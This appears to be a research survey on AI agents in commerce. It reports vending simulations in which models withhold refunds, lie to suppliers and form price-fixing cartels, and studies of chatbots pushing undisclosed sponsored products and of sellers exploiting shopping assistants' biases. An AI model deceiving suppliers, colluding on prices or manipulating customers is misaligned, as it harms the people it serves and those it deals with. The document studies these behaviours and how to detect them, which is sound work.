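### Simulated vending businesses

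Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests how trained models behave when they run a business. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with 500 dollars and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It buys stock, sets prices and deals with customers. According to TechFeed, the final bank balance is the only score. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists complications such as late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. The simulation doesn't retrain the model, so any misconduct comes from its earlier training and the instruction to make money.

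Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, withheld refunds from customers. Claude World quotes the model's review of its year, in which it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40 percent discount.

Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that the model behaved better than its recent predecessors but performed much worse in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned with the next model tested, Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

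In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 topped the leaderboard with an average of $11,182 over five solo runs, though Andon Labs thinks a skilled human could make $63,000. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 lied to suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechFeed notes that days earlier, Anthropic had said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both claims could be true, since a model can be honest on average and still lie when running a shop.

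The company also runs a competition in which several models sell side by side and can email each other. In the July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the models $1.50. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Some reports, including Retail Systems', mistakenly give Opus 5's solo score as the result of this round.

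Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. These counts are a poor measure of harm to customers, who gain when a seller breaks a price-fixing agreement. The ignored refund requests are more relevant, but they are not always exploitation in the sense used here, because a customer who knows she is owed a refund and can't get it hasn't made a mistake.

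The simulations leave it unclear whether misconduct raises profits. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.5 won in April with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. But Opus 4.8, which behaved better than Opus 4.7, earned much less. These models differ in ability as well as honesty, so a fair test would run the same model with and without a rule requiring it to pay the refunds it owes.

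### From simulations to real customers

Of these experiments, only the one by Dezfouli and colleagues showed a program learning to act against real people's interests. Tests of Llama's pitches on real people showed that training on simulated customers can make a model more persuasive. The evidence for the other findings, including the targeting of susceptible users and the withheld refunds, comes from simulations.

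Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real shops. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where language models chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Anthropic took part in a similar trial, Project Vend. The customers in these trials were hardly typical, and a few office machines give an agent little data for learning people's weaknesses.

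A large company has much more data, and El and Zou estimate that one training run took only an hour or two on a single processor. When they tried to train a commercial OpenAI model in the same way, OpenAI rejected training on election speeches but allowed it on sales pitches.

For systems already in use, the strongest evidence is still about what people chose to reward, as with DraftKings' promotions and Amazon's sign-up pages. To show that a deployed program had found a weakness in customers by itself, researchers would need to know what it was rewarded for, compare its behavior before and after training, and see which customers it treated differently, but companies rarely publish any of this.

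## AI sales agents, AI shopping assistants and who gains

A company can make a language model sell against customers' interests without retraining it, by writing that goal into the *system prompt*, the instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation and that customers don't see. Customers can use AI too. A *shopping assistant* is an AI agent that searches, compares or buys for a customer, and it might catch a fee notice she would have missed. Whether she gains depends on how well it resists sellers' tricks and how sellers respond.

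### Advisers with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to talk through imaginary decisions with a chatbot. Some participants chose products, and others chose how to handle emotional problems such as a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the product scenarios, the harmful options were a product that didn't exist, one that went far beyond the buyer's needs and one that would make the buyer dependent on it.

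Participants rated the options before and after the conversation. One chatbot tried to help them, one had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and one had the same kind of goal plus a set of established psychological tactics. The results for products were:

| Chatbot | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% |
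| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different rates of harmful moves, 35.8 percent for the neutral chatbot and 62.3 percent for the one with a hidden goal, but the gap is still large. In the emotional scenarios, the hidden goal raised the rate from 12.8 to 42.3 percent.

The tactics added little to the hidden goal's effect on people's decisions, so a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to get that effect. In the product scenarios, the tactics did raise the share of people who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, from 13.2 percent with the hidden goal alone to 28.9 percent. Most people in both groups still called the chatbot helpful.

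Nobody in this experiment spent money, and people might be more careful when they do. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) came closer to real shopping in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The last column shows how accurately participants named the promoted books afterwards. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

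| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

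The labels made so little difference that it could have been due to chance. Hiding the persuasion worked, but it reduced the chatbot's sponsored choices by a third, so a company can't fully hide the persuasion without weakening it.

It is less clear that the chatbot exploited anyone. The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and participants didn't pay for them. Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. About a third kept the book, however they had shopped. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by about 1 point in the search group. So roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book after persuasion changed their minds. This probably understates the effect, because participants could swap the book only for a dollar, not for the book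 they would otherwise have picked.

### Chatbots told to favour sponsors

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. An advertisement can appear beside an answer without changing it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a company instead asks the chatbot to favour sponsors in its advice.

Researchers had 23 language models recommend flights for a booking site. Each model saw a cheap flight and a similar flight from a sponsor at almost twice the price. The traveller knew about neither. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour sponsors but didn't require it. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1 and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

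On average, the models recommended the sponsor's flight to 64 percent of travellers who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. This resembles ordinary price discrimination, since a rich traveller will miss the money less, but she still gains nothing by paying double for a similar flight, and the sale depends on her not knowing about the cheaper one.

In another test, the traveller asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and many models brought up the sponsor's flight anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops, so a check for false facts would have passed every conversation. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average.

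Most models recommended the sponsor less often when told to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90 percent of the time. A company that wants honest advice for its customers therefore can't assume that such an instruction works without testing it on the model it uses.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. The ten recommended the sponsor's flight 46.9 percent of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53 percent of the time. When the traveller first asked for a neutral comparison table, those rates fell to 1.0 percent and zero.

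The chatbots would evidently give the full comparison to anyone who asked, much as a sophisticated customer can untick the rental firm's pre-ticked box in seconds. But a traveller who doesn't suspect that the chatbot has sponsors has little reason to ask for it, so she pays for the more expensive flight.

A table also can't help someone who shouldn't buy the product at all. In one test, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, and a user said they were in financial trouble. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 conversations, and the other ten models did so in 95.8 percent. The instruction was firmer than in the flight test, so the result shows how readily the models obeyed, not what they would have chosen on their own.

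These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Maier and colleagues first got a rate of only 4.7 percent for models recommending the sponsor's flight, because the model judging the answers kept running out of space and marking them unclear. GPT-4o's final rate was 45 percent, well below the roughly 71 percent implied by the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model. Most of the models in both studies are now well behind the best ones, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that a mild instruction can be enough to make a model favor a sponsor.

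### How easily sellers can sway a shopping assistant

A customer with her own assistant no longer has to trust the seller's chatbot, but sellers can try to influence the assistant. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 language models. In each trial, a model compared two product pages and put one product in the basket. The researchers varied which page came first and added messages such as "This product is a best seller!" to some pages. Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the same pairs.

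The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to a product's chance of being chosen. The medians come from the paper's results for individual models. For viewing order, they measure the size of the effect regardless of direction, because some models favoured the first page and others the second.

| Cue | People | Median model | Most affected model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen first | 4.0 | 10.0 | 88.8 |
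| Higher customer rating | 5.0 | 48.8 | 81.2 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Added message | 9.9 | 8.8 | 37.2 |

Some effects passed 90 points when the researchers removed other differences between the products. With equal ratings, Llama 4 Maverick was 93 points more likely to choose the cheaper product, and GPT-4.1 Nano was 92 points more likely to choose the one shown first. People weren't given this version of the test, so their effects of 4 to 10 points are not strictly comparable with the models' effects of over 90.

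Most customers would want a shopping assistant to choose the cheaper of two equally rated products, but choosing whatever is on the first page is a mistake that a seller or website could profit from.

The median model was no more swayed by added messages than people were. But messages had more effect when the assistant had few other reasons to prefer one product. When ratings and prices were equal, they shifted GPT-4o's choices by 62 points. Some of the messages, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", could be useful to customers if true. Customers can also protect themselves to some extent. When the researchers told the assistant that the user distrusted expert recommendations, endorsements lost nearly all their effect.

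Newer models are still highly susceptible to nudges, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which tested six leading models from three companies. Letting a model reason before acting changed which nudges worked but didn't remove the bias, though it helped some of the larger models resist default options.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows. All three favoured the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller that moved up from the bottom row could roughly double its price without losing sales. Telling the assistants to ignore position made little difference.

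An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it slightly, to 8 or 9 percent. Because the badge influenced the AI assistants' choices so strongly, a shop could be tempted to sell it.

The researchers then had a language model act for one seller. They gave it the page and every product's sales, and it rewrote the seller's description without inventing features. They showed the assistants the same page arrangements before and after the rewrite, so only the description had changed. The seller's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

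The results varied widely around those averages. In three-quarters of the combinations of product and assistant, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, while one phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini. Allouah and colleagues didn't measure whether customers ended up with worse products. Sales figures don't distinguish rewrites that inform the assistant, by making a useful feature easier to find, from rewrites that exploit it, by merely using wording it tends to select.

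### When the platform and its sellers both learn

A platform and its sellers can each learn to exploit the biases of shopping assistants. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* measured how much consumers lose as a result in a simulated market. The platform chose how much weight to give product quality and sellers' payments for prominence when ranking products. Six sellers chose how much to pay and how heavily to tune their descriptions to the assistant.

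A formula simulated the shopping assistant by scoring each product on quality and price, then adding points for things that shouldn't matter, such as a high position, a badge or a tuned description. Allouah and colleagues, among others, had measured such biases in real language models, and these measurements guided the size of the biases in the formula. The consumer's benefit was the quality of the product she got minus its price.

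| Who learns | Consumer's average benefit | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learned, consumers lost more than twice the 17.4 percent they would have lost if the two effects added up. But this joint loss is only about a third larger than the loss from the platform alone, so most of the harm comes from the platform.

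When sellers acted on their own, they helped consumers, because those with better products earned more per sale and could spend more on tuning their descriptions. This pushed the assistant towards better products. Once the platform sold the top positions, a bad seller could buy a position where tuning worked well. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 percent.

The result depends on good products having the highest profit margins. That may be false in markets with hidden fees, where a bad product can have a high margin because buyers underestimate its cost. Sellers of such products could afford the most tuning, and might harm consumers even on a platform that ranked honestly. The simulation also starts from a platform that ranks purely by quality. Few real platforms do, so the simulated losses don't predict how much worse shopping would get today.

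Most of the harm came from the assistant's preference for products in certain positions. A developer could weaken this preference by having the assistant compare the products several times in random orders. The fix is worth making because so many customers use the same few assistants. A trick that works on a popular assistant affects everyone who uses it, including shoppers who might not have fallen for the trick themselves.

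### When sellers react to assistants

Some evidence suggests that assistants can help real shoppers. Shoppers can overpay when sellers reveal mandatory charges only during the purchase. Huang and Xiao cite a 2025 field experiment by Lu and colleagues in which a tool that displayed the full price eliminated most of this overpayment among its users. But sellers that profit from fees will probably change their prices if many customers start avoiding those fees.

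The theory of hidden fees predicts that customers without assistants will then pay more. In the earlier rental example, half of the customers paid a 12-dollar extra, and competition held the advertised price at 74 dollars. If assistants cancelled the extra for half of those customers, firms would have to advertise 77 dollars to break even. A naive renter without an assistant would pay 89 dollars in total instead of 86.

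Huang and Xiao tested this in 30 simulated markets. Language models played the renters, their assistants and six competing sellers. Half of the 200 renters in each market received an assistant that could cancel the contract's pre-ticked extra online once the renter approved its plan. Only the renter could avoid the refuelling charge, by filling the tank.

The simulated renters had the information they needed but often didn't act on it in time. In preliminary tests, they read the terms on 82.5 percent of days but cancelled the extra in time on only 36 percent of rentals. An assistant that could act raised the cancellation rate to 97 percent, and one that could only give advice and reminders raised it to 93 percent. Without an assistant, renters also failed to book a car on about one day in six and then had to pay 120 dollars for taxis.

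When the researchers didn't let sellers change their contracts, assistants saved their users 13.7 dollars a day. When sellers could react, the saving fell to 8.7 dollars. Of that, 5.0 dollars came from lower bills and 3.7 from having a car instead of taking taxis. Sellers raised their daily rates by about 4.4 dollars and cut their fees, recovering a little over half of the fee income they had lost.

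A simpler simulation, in which everyone followed fixed rules, had predicted that renters without assistants would pay 3.6 dollars a day more. In the language-model markets they paid 0.4 dollars more, with a margin of error from 0.6 dollars less to 1.3 dollars more. They avoided most of the predicted increase because sellers that dropped a fee dropped it for everyone. The share of rentals on which they paid the extra fee was 30 percentage points lower, which roughly offset the higher daily rates.

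I wouldn't rely much on this reassuring result. In the first ten markets alone, there was a cost of 1.7 dollars, which disappeared only when the researchers added twenty more markets. The simulated renters were also unrealistic, since studies find that at most 1 percent of real shoppers open the small print. In a variant with rule-based renters who didn't read the terms, sellers obstructed cancellation at half of the storefronts, and renters without assistants paid an estimated 5.6 dollars more. That estimate is too noisy to rule out zero, but renters who don't read the terms are closer to real ones.

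Sellers could also fight the assistants directly. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, renters with assistants cancelled in time on just 13 percent of rentals. This worked even though the seller couldn't see who had an assistant. The phone requirement doesn't turn any customers away, and naive renters don't notice it because they weren't going to cancel anyway. Its effect is on renters with assistants, who lose the protection that made them sophisticated.

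Few sellers in the main simulation used such obstacles, perhaps because avoiding them could earn a transparency badge that customers valued. Real companies can keep assistants out in other ways, and Huang and Xiao mention lawsuits against buying agents and tests meant to block automated visitors. A phone requirement would matter less if assistants could make the call.

### Mistakes that sellers can aim for

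An AI shopping assistant that usually chooses well can still cost its user a lot if sellers learn which mistakes it makes. Suppose contracts come in ten equally common forms. One assistant misreads one form and overpays by 5 dollars on it, so its user loses an average of 50 cents per contract. Another misreads three forms and overpays by 2 dollars on each, so its user loses an average of 60 cents. If sellers instead write every contract in whichever form costs the user most, the first assistant's user loses 5 dollars per contract, compared with 2 dollars for the second's.

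*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) found signs of this in a simulated market with two subscription sellers. Each seller chose a markup and one of three ways of writing its terms. All three disclosed everything, but the hardest used annual amounts and prices per 100 units, which the buyer had to convert. A language model chose between the offers. It picked the best option 84 percent of the time when it had a calculator and 69 percent of the time when it received a verified total for each offer.

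Ning then worked out which offers would be profitable for sellers with each kind of buyer. In the worst case for consumers, they gained 53 units when buyers had verified totals and 33 when buyers had the calculator. Buyers with the calculator made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes gave sellers more profitable ways to charge high prices.

Ning's study is weak evidence that verified totals beat calculators in general. Verified totals still did better in scenarios that Ning had held back, as long as the sellers' strategies stayed fixed. But when Ning recalculated the sellers' best strategies on resampled scenarios, the advantage ranged from −13 to +34 units. The study is a good reason to test assistants against sellers who adapt.

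An assistant can also reveal how much its user would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, a language model shopped for headphones on behalf of imaginary customers, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a consultant who often flew. The model was given a description of the customer but no budget. Another model then read its conversation with the seller and estimated the most the customer would pay. The estimate rose by about a dollar for every dollar the researchers added to the customer's intended maximum.

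The estimates were still off by 48 dollars on average, for budgets between 50 and 500 dollars. Removing personal details from the conversation did little to hide the customer's budget, because the assistant's questions and reactions to prices also gave clues to it. When the assistant instead had a confidential budget and no description of the customer, the estimate rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar of budget. A customer who wants to keep her limit private may therefore do better to give her assistant a budget than a personal description, although the assistant will then know less about what suits her. The experiment didn't test whether sellers would use the estimates to raise prices.

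### Whether people notice that their agent did worse

If both sides use AI, the side with the better agent may get the better price. *The Automated but Risky Game* found that different models got significantly different deals for their users, and that some overspent or accepted unreasonable offers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents bargained for a week without consulting the employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

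Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four, it secretly gave each person an even chance of having Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

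The employees saw the results of all four markets before rating their deals, but didn't know which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If people had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three.

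This was a small, friendly market among colleagues, and a dollar or two may have mattered less to them than getting something they liked. A person who paid 14 dollars for an item her agent could have had for 12 may still have understood the deal, and if so, the seller didn't exploit her in the sense used here. But ordinary customers would find a weak agent even harder to spot, because they would see only their own agent's deal.

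Some employees told their agents to bargain aggressively, but Anthropic found no significant effect on how often they sold items, how much they paid or, after adjusting for their higher asking prices, how much they received.

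## How to detect exploitation

Customers can rarely tell from their own deals whether a company is exploiting them, but regulators, researchers and reporters can find out more. How much they can learn depends on whether they can access the company's records, experiment on its customers, inspect its software, or see only what any customer sees.

### Comparing customers in company records

An investigator with a company's records can sort customers by sophistication, then compare how much the company earns from each group and how it treats them. The investigator has to measure sophistication by something other than profit, or the comparison is circular. For a rental firm, the measure could be whether a customer cancels the pre-ticked extra. For a sportsbook, it could be closing line value, which compares the odds a customer took with the final odds before the event. Treatment includes discounts,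 limits, refusals and closed accounts.

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission made a similar comparison and found that sportsbooks tended to lower limits for bettors who beat the closing odds and raise them for those who didn't. Such a result shows that a company favours its less skilled customers, but not that it exploits them. The records of the rental firm and the market maker in the earlier examples would look alike, because records of what people paid don't show what they believed.

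Three kinds of further data would help to tell exploitation from a defence against adverse selection:

- **Price movements after the sale.** An informed trader costs the market maker money because the price moves her way after she trades. A renter who cancels the extra costs the firm 6 dollars whatever happens to the price of cars. If a firm loses money on sophisticated customers without any such movement, adverse selection isn't the reason.
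- **Treatment of customers who pose no risk.** Take only bettors who never beat the closing odds and who stake similar amounts. The sportsbook has no need to defend itself against any of them. If it still sends bonuses to 40 percent of those who expect to break even and 10 percent of those who know what they are losing, it needs another explanation.
- **Customers' beliefs.** The investigator can ask a random sample what they expect to pay or lose and check the answers against their accounts, as Brown and colleagues did with sports bettors.

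Massachusetts staff suggested asking sportsbooks for the number of bets and the amount staked, which would show whether they simply raise limits for their busiest customers. These figures would help with the second comparison but wouldn't reveal beliefs.

On 28 October, the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies to provide detailed information on personalised pricing. *FTC probes whether major US companies charge customers different prices* (Sinkewicz, 2026) names Delta, Uber and Walmart among them. The agency could learn a lot about who pays more, but to find exploitation it would also need some evidence of what those customers had misunderstood.

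A company can make its records look better by closing the accounts of the customers it likes least instead of limiting them, because closed accounts drop out of the comparison. It can also supply averages that hide differences between groups. Investigators should therefore ask for account-level records that include closed accounts and rejected applicants.

### Telling a random group the full cost

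The most direct test is to explain the deal to some customers and see whether they still want it. Suppose a sportsbook shows 10,000 randomly chosen customers its usual parlay page, and shows another 10,000 the same page with a notice: "On average, people lose 17 dollars of every 100 they stake on this bet." The sportsbook then compares its profit per customer in the two groups, including customers who didn't bet.

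If profit falls from 8 dollars per customer to 3 when a notice tells customers the cost, then 5 of the 8 dollars depended on customers not knowing it. The drop may come from only some of the customers. If half of them already knew the cost and brought in 3 dollars each with or without the notice, then the other half brought in 13 dollars each without it and 3 with it.

This test can distinguish the rental firm from the market maker. A notice about the extra would eliminate the rental firm's fee income, but most of the market maker's customers would still trade after reading what trading costs them.

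Profit might also fall because the notice was alarming or slowed people down. To check, the investigator can show a third group an equally prominent notice about something harmless. If profit falls to 7 dollars in that group, the information accounts for 4 dollars of the drop rather than 5. She should also ask customers afterwards what they think the bet costs. If the notice left them believing they would lose 40 dollars of every 100, it replaced one false belief with another.

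A small fall in profit doesn't clear the company unless the notice changed customers' beliefs. When Brown and colleagues showed bettors their past results, the bettors' predictions didn't become more realistic, so a test with that notice would have missed the mistake. Suppose profit falls from $8 to $6, and a follow-up survey finds that the notice corrected only half of the customers who had been wrong. If the others would have reacted the same way, about $4 of the original $8 depended on the mistake.

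The test measures how much of the company's profit depends on the mistake at current prices. The 5 dollars is not the amount customers would save if everyone learned the truth, because a rental firm that lost its fee income would raise its advertised price, as in the first example.

A gambling company's profit varies so much from customer to customer that an investigator has to compare large groups. If profit per customer has a standard deviation of 100 dollars, she needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-dollar difference in average profit at the usual level of statistical significance. If a few heavy losers raise the standard deviation to 300 dollars, she needs about 56,000 in each group.

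A company that ran this test on itself could write the notice in jargon, choose experienced customers, or send extra bonuses to the people who saw the notice. A regulator should therefore write the notice, assign customers to the groups, and check that the company otherwise treats the groups alike.

Regulators may often only need to ask a company for its old test results, since a company that constantly tests its pages has probably tried a clear one. StubHub's comparison of showing fees early and showing them late was in effect a disclosure experiment, and Amazon had already seen sign-ups fall when it tested a clearer Prime page.

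### Addiction and weak self-control

Someone with a gambling problem may know what a bet costs and place it anyway. In the example, her losses would be part of the 3 dollars that remained after the notice, and the sportsbook could point to them as proof that its customers understand what they are buying. Such losses may be large. ProPublica's *Our Reporter Spent 10 Weeks Gambling on DraftKings* (2026) cites a 2024 Connecticut study that attributed 51 percent of sports betting revenue to problem gamblers.

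This income comes from exploitation, in the sense used here, if she expected to stop after one bet, because she then made the same mistake as the casino visitor who took the free game. If she knew she wouldn't stop, she wasn't mistaken about the deal, so this isn't exploitation in that sense, though the company may still be doing her serious harm.

Brown and colleagues measured self-control separately by offering participants a "Bet Less Bonus", which paid them for reducing their betting. Someone with perfect self-control would value this offer only for the money, while someone who expects to bet more than she wants to would also value it for helping her hold back. On average, participants valued the bonus 12 percent more than they would have without self-control problems.

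Stanford IFDM converts this into 0.7 cents per dollar staked, a tenth of the effect of overoptimism. That average may hide serious problems. A fifth of the participants said they bet too much, and if they accounted for the whole effect, it would average 3.5 cents per dollar for them. People whose betting is out of control may also be less willing to share their accounts with researchers.

Another test is to let a random group choose next week's maximum stake in advance, with no way to raise it. If profit falls, some of it came from bets that people had wanted to avoid. If profit doesn't fall, that proves little when few people set a limit. In the Stanford study, many participants who saw that they had a self-control problem still didn't set a limit, apparently because they weren't sure how much they would want to bet later.

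### Inspecting and testing the software

An investigator with access to a pricing or sales program can first check what the program is rewarded for, such as sign-ups alone or sign-ups minus refunds. She can then list the data it uses and remove one item at a time. If the program's offers change without data on late-night logins or repeated deposits, those signals affected its decisions. But the signals may have a harmless cause, such as working night shifts.

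She can learn more with simulated customers who differ in only one bias. For an online shop, she might create two customers with the same income and tastes. A product is worth 50 dollars to each of them, but one knows this and the other thinks it is worth 80. She gives each a realistic history of clicks and purchases, because the program can respond to the bias only if the bias leaves traces in the data. If the program quotes the first customer 50 dollars and the second 80, the bias has cost the second customer 30 dollars.

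A third simulated customer, for whom the product really is worth 80 dollars, shows why the program chose its price. If the program also quotes her 80, it is basing the price on what people will pay, whether or not they are mistaken. If it quotes her 70, it is charging extra for the mistake.

An investigator can test whether an agent's reward leads it to exploit customers by training fresh copies of it in two simulated markets, one where some customers overlook fees and one where nobody does. If the copies hide fees only in the first market, that would be strong evidence that they learned to take advantage of customers who overlook them. Real customers may behave differently from simulated ones, so the investigator should also check the results against company records.

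She should also break down every result by customer type, because an average can hide harm to a small group, as it could with the chatbot Williams and colleagues trained.

A company could hand over a cleaned-up copy of its program, or it could remove a sensitive variable but keep others that reveal the same information. One safeguard is to run data from a sample of last month's customers through the copy and check whether it reproduces the prices and offers they received.

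Simulated customers have another advantage, which is that the tester knows what they want. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, built a shopping assistant that asks one question before recommending one of two products. In one example, headphones A and B have the same battery life. B is more comfortable, while A is better on another feature. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two shoppers answer truthfully:

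| | First shopper | Second shopper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on A's strong feature | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Weight on comfort | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Weight on battery life | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Answer | Comfort | Comfort |
| Recommendation | B | B |
| Value of A to her, after price | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| Value of B to her, after price | 0.525 | 0.801 |

The two conversations are identical, so an outsider who reads both can't tell that the assistant served the first shopper badly and the second well.

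Li then ran 40 cases in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote the question and a separate recommender didn't know which product had a sponsor. When the model was free to ask a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time. When Li told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the rate rose to 70 percent. Twelve shoppers ended up worse off and none better off. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit but asked the model to stay helpful, had no effect.

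Another model reviewed 20 of the one-sided conversations. It judged every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, including five that left her much worse off by Li's measure. But it marked all 20 conversations as failures when asked whether the assistant's question covered the real trade-off. Auditors therefore need to check an assistant's questions as well as its recommendations. Li's shoppers and products were very simple, and the harm appeared only when the assistant was explicitly told to cause it, so the experiment doesn't show that real assistants do this.

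### Test accounts

Outsiders can open pairs of accounts that differ in only one respect and compare what the company offers them. Making the accounts behave like people is hard. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 accounts that language models ran on the social network X for 24 days in November 2024. Each account had one of 14 invented personalities. The model read each post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

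Each personality had 80 accounts, which the researchers randomly split between a standard profile and versions with a different age, gender or location. Because the personality stayed the same, they could attribute differences in what X showed to the profile. Changing the profile made little difference on average, but within individual personalities the researchers found about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce. These effects went in different directions, so someone who checked only the average would have concluded that X mostly ignored the profile details.

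X was choosing posts rather than prices, but the method could work for shops. To look for exploitation, an investigator would reverse the design, keeping the profile the same and changing one habit. Half the accounts could always open the fee details, and the other half could never open them. If the second half then saw higher fees, the shop would be responding to the habit or to something that followed from it. But the shop's first response changes what each account sees and does next, so after a few weeks the accounts differ in many ways.

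Small tests can miss large differences. If a company sends bonuses to 20 percent of careful customers and 30 percent of careless ones, an investigator needs about 300 accounts of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. To make the same comparison separately for five types of customer, she needs about 300 careful and 300 careless accounts for each type.

New accounts also lack the years of purchase history that a shop may have on a real customer. A program that has learned to recognise people who never cancel subscriptions won't find any among three-week-old accounts. Finding no difference between new accounts is therefore weak evidence about long-standing customers. Building a longer history takes time and, in a shop or casino, money.

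Researchers also face legal obstacles. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that researchers often conceal that their accounts are fake, because a company that knew might treat those accounts differently. Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic before they started.

### Volunteers and undercover reporters

Volunteers have real histories, so they avoid the problem of new accounts. The Groundwork Collaborative investigation of Instacart shows how to rule out other explanations for price differences. In most tests, volunteers chose in-store pickup, so delivery costs couldn't explain the differences. Shoppers fell into distinct groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. One Target store had seven such groups. Glitches or slow updates are unlikely to produce such a neat pattern, but random price tests would.

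But each test produced only about 39 usable responses on average, and the investigators collected shopping history only for the Target tests. They therefore had little chance of finding a small link between a person's past behaviour and her prices. Many volunteers were Consumer Reports members, who probably compare prices more than most people. If a shop charged naive customers more, a test with this group could easily miss it.

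Newer projects ask volunteers for longer records. ProPublica has built a browser extension that lets DraftKings and FanDuel customers download and share their betting histories, as Pearson describes. Consumer Reports' *Join The Data Hunt* asks active users of betting and prediction-market apps in six American states to request their own data under privacy laws. Such records could show whether bonuses followed heavy losses, but not what would have happened if the same person had bet more carefully. People who have lost a lot may also be especially keen to take part, which would skew the sample.

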